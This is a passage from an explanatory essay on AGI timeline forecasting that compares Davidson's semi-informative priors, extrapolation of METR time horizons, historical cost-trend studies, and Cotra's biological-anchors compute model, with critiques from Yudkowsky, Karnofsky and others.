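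Davidson agreed that a constant chance is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in the first year of research. In one reply, he modeled AGI as several independent tasks that researchers must all complete. The annual chance of AGI is then very low at first, rises over several decades and later declines. When he kept the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%, his forecast for 2036 was 4.2% with one task, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Extra tasks raise the forecast because they almost rule out the earliest years, so the same 25% is spread over fewer years.

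The comparison shows that the shape of the curve matters less than the critic supposed. But that result holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many tasks remain. Davidson also calculated the odds for a forecaster who knows that three independent tasks remain, each of which people have failed to complete for 64 years. Even with Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability of 1/2 for each task, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is only 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single task. Knowing how much work is left can therefore change the forecast far more than the choice of distribution.

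He also argued more broadly that a different distribution would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, provided it reflected the same views about how hard AGI is and how quickly the inputs will grow. He admitted that the argument was not watertight. It also relies on those views, which are the weakest part of the framework. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), complained that many mathematical papers make readers dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. Here the most important assumptions are the judgments about reference classes, and checking the algebra would not show whether they are right.

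Another academic reviewer objected to summarizing such deep uncertainty in a single probability. The reviewer preferred a set of weighted probability distributions and a decision rule that limits how much people might regret their choice. Suppose that, of five equally plausible distributions, four imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. Averaging them may suggest that preparing for AGI is not worthwhile, but someone trying to minimize their worst possible regret would prepare anyway. Davidson's single figure hides this disagreement, though his range of 1% to 18% shows some of it.

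Davidson also argued that the framework, despite its generality, would not assign high probability to absurd events such as finding the philosopher's stone, because the inputs would be very different. No serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people searched for it for centuries without success, and most experts think it impossible. He had a weaker answer to the worry that the framework would give similar forecasts for AGI and for somewhat easier or harder milestones. The reference classes rely on vague words such as "ambitious", and he conceded that his judgments might not change if the definition of AGI changed slightly.

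### Evidence the framework leaves out

Davidson wrote that one weakness of the framework is that it excludes evidence about how close AGI is, which for some people is "the most important evidence we have". He also meant to exclude the opinions of AI researchers and any estimate of the computation AGI requires. He acknowledged that his use of brain and evolutionary compute broke the last restriction, but he included it because the results were similar to those from his other methods.

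In 2021 he thought the missing evidence made the near-term forecasts too high. AI systems were still far from being able to run a company or conduct scientific research, so AGI in the next few years seemed less likely than the framework implied. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

AGI did not arrive by then, so this lower figure is roughly what the framework gives someone who learned nothing else about AI in the meantime. AI progress since 2021 is a reason for a higher estimate.

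Davidson did not recommend the framework for every forecast. A semi-informative prior is unnecessary for predicting the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date. It is also of little use when people can measure a project's progress and speed. For example, the number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades, so extending that curve was a better way to predict when the number would pass a given threshold.

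## Extending measured trends in AI capability

Transistor counts are easy to extrapolate because the trend and the milestone have the same unit. For AI, forecasters must first choose something to measure, then decide what value would count as reaching the milestone.

Trend extrapolation falls between an ignorance prior and a mechanistic model. It uses data about AI, but it assumes that the causes of progress will continue to have the same effect without identifying what those causes are.

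### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR assembled tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. It paid skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they could, and used the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the length of each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the set METR used until May 2026 lacked a usable human time. For those tasks, METR relied on an expert's estimate.

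METR then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where α is higher for abler models and β describes how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which *p* is 1/2. The left side is then zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β is 0.6, for instance, it is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

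The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and AI models usually finish such tasks several times faster. The even chance of success applies to two-hour tasks as a group, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

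### From one hour to 27

In early 2023, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes. The best models reached about an hour by March 2025, five hours by the end of that year and twelve hours in February 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Because the tasks changed, the February and November figures alone don't give a reliable growth rate.

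METR first estimated, in March 2025, that time horizons were doubling every seven months. The estimate depends on the trend's start date. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The revision lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks were better, but acknowledged that they probably measured a slightly different trend.

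Errors in the human completion times affect the growth rate of AI time horizons less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also distort the doubling time.

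### Extending the curve

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the 27-hour horizon of November 2026, so the horizon must double about 6.2 more times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes 22 months, until about September 2028. At the original rate of seven months per doubling, it takes 43 months, until the middle of 2030.

The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

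| Horizon required, in working time | Doublings from 27 hours | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| One year | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months | 17 months |
| Three years | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months | 20 months |
| 125 years | 13.2 | 47 months | 92 months | 27 months |
| No finite length | Unlimited | Never | Never | 36 months |

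Because growth is exponential, an error in the starting point changes the forecast dates fairly little. If METR's figure for November 2026 was 2.3 times the true horizon, each date in the third column moves only four months later. An error in the growth rate matters more because it affects every later doubling.

The curve does not determine which horizon counts as the milestone or whether growth will stay exponential, so the forecaster must decide both to get a date.

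### Which horizon counts as the milestone

The AI Futures Project uses time horizons in its model to estimate how much effective compute automating coding will require. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because he found the latest Claude model so impressive. With his estimate of four months per doubling, this change brings his forecast for automated coding forward by about six months, even though the measured trend is the same. His judgement may well be right, but it can't be derived from METR's graph.

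Choosing a threshold is hard partly because METR's tasks differ from most jobs. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. Lewis notes in *General capability* (2026) that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than these contractors at tasks from maintaining METR's code. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold change in the threshold moves the forecast by about a year.

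METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR found that AI models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

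In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR-style forecasts with data from inside AI companies. Naam estimated that the 80% horizon METR's trend implied for a given model was 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times longer than the one Google observed. If the ratio stayed at 33, performance on real work would lag behind performance on the tests by about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam found that the ratio was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolated one from June to October 2026.

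A widening gap would be a serious problem for the forecasts in the table, because no fixed adjustment could correct for it. But the evidence covers only a few months, and Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from another index of AI capability. Some of the tasks in the companies' records may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make the internal horizons too short.

### Straight lines on different scales

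Extrapolation depends on the choice of scale, much as the principle of indifference depends on the choice of partition. A forecaster who knew only that the horizon was one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026 could draw a straight line through those two points. On a linear scale, the horizon grows by 1.3 hours a month and reaches 2,000 hours about 126 years later. On a logarithmic scale, it doubles 4.75 times in 20 months and reaches 2,000 hours about 26 months later.

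Measurements can rule out some of the answers here, unlike in van Fraassen's cube factory. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours, and better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

Later data made the choice harder. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves by fitting each to the earlier part of a record and checking its predictions against the rest. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, including METR's horizon. Two separate trends described the data best, one for ordinary language models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But several curves in which progress keeps accelerating did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

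Another argument is that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. The argument doesn't establish when the acceleration will begin or how strong it will be. Lifland and colleagues reported strong disagreement about this, which leads to vastly different forecasts.

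Lewis doubts that any scale measures AI capability itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that upgrade would have been a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. Progress looks much steadier when measured by the share of tasks each model completed, which rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because people need disproportionately more time as tasks get harder.

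Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings of the horizon are harder for AI models than others. They estimated how difficult each task was for the models and compared this with how long people took to complete it. Difficulty hardly rose with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that measured horizons had grown exponentially.

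This matters mainly because forecasters want to predict when AGI or automated research will arrive, rather than when AI will reach a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tests. They therefore have to translate hours into an ability that the tests only partly measure.

### Records from other technologies

The best evidence that extrapolation can work comes from prices. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies. For each, it forecasts later costs using only the data available at a past date, then compares the forecasts with the actual costs.

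They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, μ is its average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock. The forecast for τ years ahead adds τ times the estimated μ to the latest value. If the shocks are independent with variance *K*², and the forecaster estimated μ from *m* yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is

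*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second from error in the estimated slope. The two are equal when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, and the second is larger at longer horizons. With a record of five yearly changes, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is five times that in a one-year forecast.

Farmer and Lafond found that a refined version of this model, which allowed successive shocks to be correlated, described the actual forecast errors well. Trends sometimes broke, but not so sharply or often that forecasting was useless. The trends varied widely. The price of coal had not fallen over the long run in 150 years, and the cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled, while solar panels had become about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Using the record of all the technologies, Farmer and Lafond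 estimated only a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Knowing a cause of these trends improved forecasts only a little. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, presumably because manufacturers learn from experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from this law with forecasts based only on time. Wright's law did slightly better, but the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

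This is less damaging to mechanistic models than it may seem, because a law based on production and a law based on time predict the same steady fall in cost when production grows at a steady rate. Their predictions differ only when production departs from its trend. Knowing the cause therefore helps a forecaster most when there is reason to expect the cause to change.

The 53 technologies are also an easier test than AI, because prices are measured in the same unit throughout and Farmer and Lafond never had to decide what price would count as a milestone.

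### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the outcomes. It scored forecasts by AI experts, company leaders, members of the public, superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

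| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
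| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic than most people about both test scores. He had also expected scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030, so progress was more than three years ahead of his forecast.

In March 2025 Todd published a list of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 given a "continuation of trend". By his count, about three of the forecasts were on track and three or four underestimated progress. The trend had become steeper in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between what the two rates implied, but progress continued at the faster rate. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

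These misses don't show that extrapolation fails. Extending the most recent trend would have produced better forecasts than Todd's, but in early 2025 extending the longer-run trend was equally reasonable. It's also easy to overgeneralize from them, because they cover only one period and Todd's questions leaned towards mathematics and programming, where AI improved fastest. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by the end of that period.

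Extrapolation would have helped little with the largest forecasting error. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, partly because he expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. He could not have estimated the size of that gap from trends in test scores.

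Cotra had a similar experience with time horizons early in 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours to allow for the recent pace continuing. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she wrote a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By November the best figure was 27 hours. That figure came from harder tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with her forecast, but the forecast looks better now than it did a month after she made it.

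### When a trend breaks

A trend can end because one of its inputs runs out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January revision, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Companies could expand this training quickly while it was a small part of their spending on compute, but raising its share from 1% to 50% gives a fifty-fold increase that cannot be repeated. The post therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

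A measure can also stop working while AI continues to improve. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of these tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimated that having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

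Problems with the measure can make progress look faster as well as slower. METR's older task set combined very short tasks with longer ones. Lewis suspects that small gains in ability raise scores more on the longer tasks. If so, steady progress would appear to accelerate when models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones, around 2024. He found a sign of this in the results for Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon falls by about a quarter if we count all its failures on short tasks as passes. The added passes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

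Lewis's explanation is not proven, and reasoning models arrived at about the same time. But he argues that Epoch AI's capabilities index could have a similar flaw, because many new tests of reasoning also appeared in 2024. If he is right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks.

Growth could also speed up because AI has begun to contribute to its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. On a graph, this feedback could look the same as the effect of a better training method or a change of test.

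A coming slowdown can be just as hard to see. If the horizon follows a logistic curve, which begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling, its growth rate is the exponential rate multiplied by 1 − *x*/*L*, where *x* is the current horizon and *L* the ceiling. With a current horizon of 27 hours and a ceiling of 2,000, growth is only about 1% slower than with no ceiling. With a ceiling of 270 hours, the horizon would never reach even two months of human work, yet current growth is just 10% slower, so the doubling time is 4.0 months instead of 3.6. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had a margin of error from 3.5 to 5.3 months, which is far too wide to detect that difference.

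## Models of how much computing power advanced AI needs

Time horizons measure what AI can already do, but some forecasters start from what developers put into it, above all computing power. They estimate how much compute the milestone requires and how quickly the available effective compute is growing, then calculate when the supply will reach the requirement. If the requirement is *G* times today's supply and the supply grows *g*-fold each year, the wait is log *G*/log *g* years.

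Growth in computing power is fairly easy to measure, but nobody can observe how much advanced AI needs until somebody has built it. Forecasters have usually estimated this requirement from the human brain, the only general intelligence they know.

### Moravec's brain-sized computer

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10 trillion operations per second. He based this on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010. One did so in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

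Human-level AI did not arrive with that hardware. Moravec may never have forecast strong AI for 2010, though Yudkowsky's dialogue treats this as a forecast that failed. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano quoted the sentence that seemed to be the source of the claim, and it gives dates only for the hardware. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Christiano took him to expect transformative AI roughly between those dates, with wide margins. Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. On either reading, it is too early to say whether the forecast was right, but in 2026 it looks rather good.

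The events of 2008 show that brain-scale hardware is not enough by itself. At best, the brain's speed indicates how much compute a finished mind needs to run. It leaves out the compute needed to produce that mind, which for a modern AI system is the compute used to train it on enormous amounts of data.

Large errors in the estimated computing requirement move the forecast date relatively little. At the growth rate of Moravec's time, an error of a factor of a thousand moved the date by only about ten years. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, two thousand times Moravec's figure. At the same growth rate, that difference moves the date by eleven years.

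### Cotra's six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the algorithms of 2020. It uses six hypotheses, or anchors, each of which relates that number to a fact about biology.

Four of them start from a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations in the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for less sophisticated designs. The compute for training is then

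*F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

where *F* is the 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience and *H* is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The rest of the formula gives the number of such stretches of experience that training requires. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and *K* and α come from experience with existing models. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data.

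The effective horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word of a customer service call gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to acquire new skills over several months might have to run that long before each piece of feedback. The effective horizon differs from METR's time horizon, since a model trained on rapid feedback could still complete long tasks.

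Suppose each lesson takes 3 × 10⁴ seconds, about eight hours, and training needs 10¹⁴ lessons. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, the total is 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ operations, about 100 billion times what GPT-3 used.

The table gives Cotra's weights, with the medians reported in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
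| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with lessons of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
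| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors count operations directly. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ in total. Cotra centred the lifetime anchor about a thousand times higher, partly because AI systems need many more examples than people do to learn a similar skill. For evolution, she assumed that our ancestors' nervous systems together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second, which comes to about 10⁴¹ over a billion years.

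She then adjusted the anchors to reflect that nobody had yet built transformative AI. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million. If that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it, so she ruled out requirements below that level and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others.

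Under Laplace's rule, every failed year lowers the chance of success. In Cotra's model, by contrast, failure with 10²³ operations is evidence against requirements near 10²³ but almost no evidence against requirements near 10³⁴. Such a failure raises the average estimate of how much more computing power is needed, but it is not evidence against success once developers have the required amount.

### Weights that come from judgement

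Cotra chose the numbers in the last column of the table by judgment, since no biological fact determines them. She began with a 90% chance that as much compute as evolution used, or less, would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon estimate or less would be. She then judged the anchors that require less compute one at a time and gave the long-horizon and evolution anchors what was left. She thought 25% was a defensible alternative to her 10% for the last row, and could see how someone might replace her 80% with something closer to a third.

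A forecaster who has no view about the anchors can't avoid this by weighting them equally, because the result depends on how we count them. The partition problem therefore also arises inside a mechanistic model. Three of the six anchors describe the same brain-sized network with different effective horizons. If we count all six separately, the lifetime anchor gets 17% of the weight. If we count those three as one, it gets 25%, five times Cotra's figure.

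The choice of how to divide the probability matters less here than in the cube factory, at least for the middle of the forecast. The weighted average of the six anchors is 34.6 orders of magnitude with Cotra's weights, 34.3 with six equal shares and 34.1 with four. The low and high anchors largely cancel out, and Astral Codex Ten noted that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with lessons of hours to days would hardly have changed the estimate. The chance of very early arrival depends more on the weights, since much of it comes from the anchor that requires the least computing power.

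Astral Codex Ten also argued that the choice of effective horizon matters little over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude. This is only partly right, because the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes nine years to cover if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

### When developers can afford it

The second half of Cotra's model projects three trends from 2025. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years until it was a million times lower. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion and double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest national economy. She based that limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

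A halving time of 2.5 years means a 1.32-fold improvement a year, and doubling every two years means 1.41-fold growth a year. With algorithms also improving 1.32-fold a year, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32).

Combining these trends with the anchors gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra assumed that it would not arrive this century if it needed more compute than evolution used.

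Strictly, these are the chances that somebody can afford the compute. She thought the model would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when data or regulation might hold developers back, and underestimate it late in the century, because by then researchers would probably have found another route. She treated the median as a rough central estimate.

Using other people's inputs in Cotra's model can move its median by decades. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) ran the model with forecasts that about thirty superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament, leaving Cotra's anchors unchanged.

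| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years on average | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

Slower growth in spending explains more of the difference than any other input. The superforecasters were too pessimistic about spending from the start, since OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though the tournament asked about algorithmic progress only in image recognition.

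They also did not believe the model, which gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs. When asked directly, they gave 3.75%. Most of their doubt was therefore about something other than chip prices or budgets, such as whether enough compute would produce transformative AI at all.

### How fast effective compute really grew

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data show 10.7-fold growth. John Crox had already made this comparison in a 2025 report card on Davidson's later model.

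The forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. About three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 3 times. Most of the remaining error comes from longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out of their models.

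If transformative AI needed twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers had in 2020, the growth rate of that compute would determine its arrival date as follows.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Cotra's inputs after 2025) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times (the forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten) | 22 | 2042 |
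| 10.7 times (Epoch AI's data) | 12 | 2032 |

The first row nearly reproduces Cotra's median, although it leaves out her limits on each trend and the spread of the anchors. The third row moves the date eighteen years earlier while keeping all her assumptions about the brain.

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress rested mainly on one measurement, from image recognition, which she then adjusted downwards. Later research suggests that the measurement itself was too low because it came from an easy task, and she was using it to predict progress on the hardest ones. The compute needed for an easy task falls slowly, because researchers have already found most of the savings, while the compute needed for a task at the frontier falls much faster. Estimates of how fast it falls differ by a factor of ten depending on the task.

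She wrote that of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about" algorithmic progress.

### Davidson's 2023 model

In 2023 Davidson published a second, different kind of forecast, which builds on Cotra's work and accounts for AI speeding up its own development. It models how the share of tasks AI can do, weighted by economic value, changes as effective compute grows. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the forecast is that AI will take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs to doing all of them.

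Davidson's requirement for full automation was 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2022. Astral Codex Ten gives the resulting median as 2043 and reports that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers moves it to 2030. The recalculation, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, uses slightly different figures and shows that the growth rates are responsible for only about half of the change, although Astral Codex Ten's account makes them seem responsible for all of it.

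| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth of 12 times a year instead of 2.5 | Late 2034 |
| Requirement of 2 × 10³² operations instead of 10³⁶ | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement, 2 × 10³² effective operations, is based on a judgement about existing AI. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective operations and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% would take an increase of six orders of magnitude in effective operations, so going from 2.5% to 100% would take a little over five.

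This is an improvement in one respect, because it starts from an AI system people can examine rather than a brain. But Crox conceded that the 2.5% is hard to support with data and might be anything from 1% to 10%. The estimate also relies on Davidson's six orders of magnitude, which he derived partly from how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

Crox then assumed that growth would slow, because companies can't multiply their spending indefinitely. His central scenario puts full automation in 2027 or 2028, the cautious one in 2035 and the aggressive one by the end of 2026. The average of the three is about 2030. The aggressive scenario now looks wrong, but the other two could still prove right.

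The slowdown matters for any forecast that uses the faster growth rate. If spending on the largest training run grew 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020, it would reach about $270 billion in 2032, close to Cotra's limit of 1% of the largest economy. After that, effective compute could grow only as fast as better chips, better algorithms and a larger economy allowed, so if twelve orders of magnitude are not enough, the next few will take much longer.

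### Whether the brain is relevant at all

Yudkowsky thinks these models measure the wrong thing. In his dialogue, the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have only crude measures of the second and almost no information about the third. Ignorance of even one is enough to ruin the forecast.

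He compares the argument from computation with one from energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive in the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he expects comparing their computation to be useless for the same reason.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, showed insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and began to succeed at tasks like vision as its consumption approached a brain's, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions and energy does not.

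Karnofsky's answer shows that compute is worth tracking, but it gives less support to any particular anchor. AI could improve steadily with compute whether advanced AI needs a thousand times more compute than a brain uses or a thousand times less.

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that growth in compute probably explained more of the progress in AI than growth in the number of researchers, because compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that compute could substitute for ideas. She asked whether a merely large advantage in compute would let the search methods of early chess programs match AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human players at Go.

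Christiano answered with an experiment on chess programs. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. Hardware had therefore contributed more to matching the 1995 winner. Software had contributed far more to reaching the 2015 level of play, which the old software could not reach on any realistic amount of hardware.

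The experiment supports Kosoy's point that better algorithms don't substitute for compute at a fixed rate. It also fits the later finding that algorithms improve faster on harder tasks. Models of effective compute treat a better algorithm as a multiplier on compute, and that multiplier depends on the task.

Yudkowsky had come close to identifying Cotra's largest error by testing her assumption about algorithmic progress against the past. If better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, they became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should then have been able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute, which he found absurd. At Epoch AI's rate of 3 times a year, algorithms would have become about 14 million times more efficient over those fifteen years.

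### An upper limit instead of a date

Karnofsky also argued that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the anchors. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train a brain-sized network with 2020 methods, without assuming that they would do so. She reasoned that by then somebody would have succeeded either that way or by some cheaper route. On this reading, the model gives a soft upper limit on the date, and new ideas can only make the date earlier.

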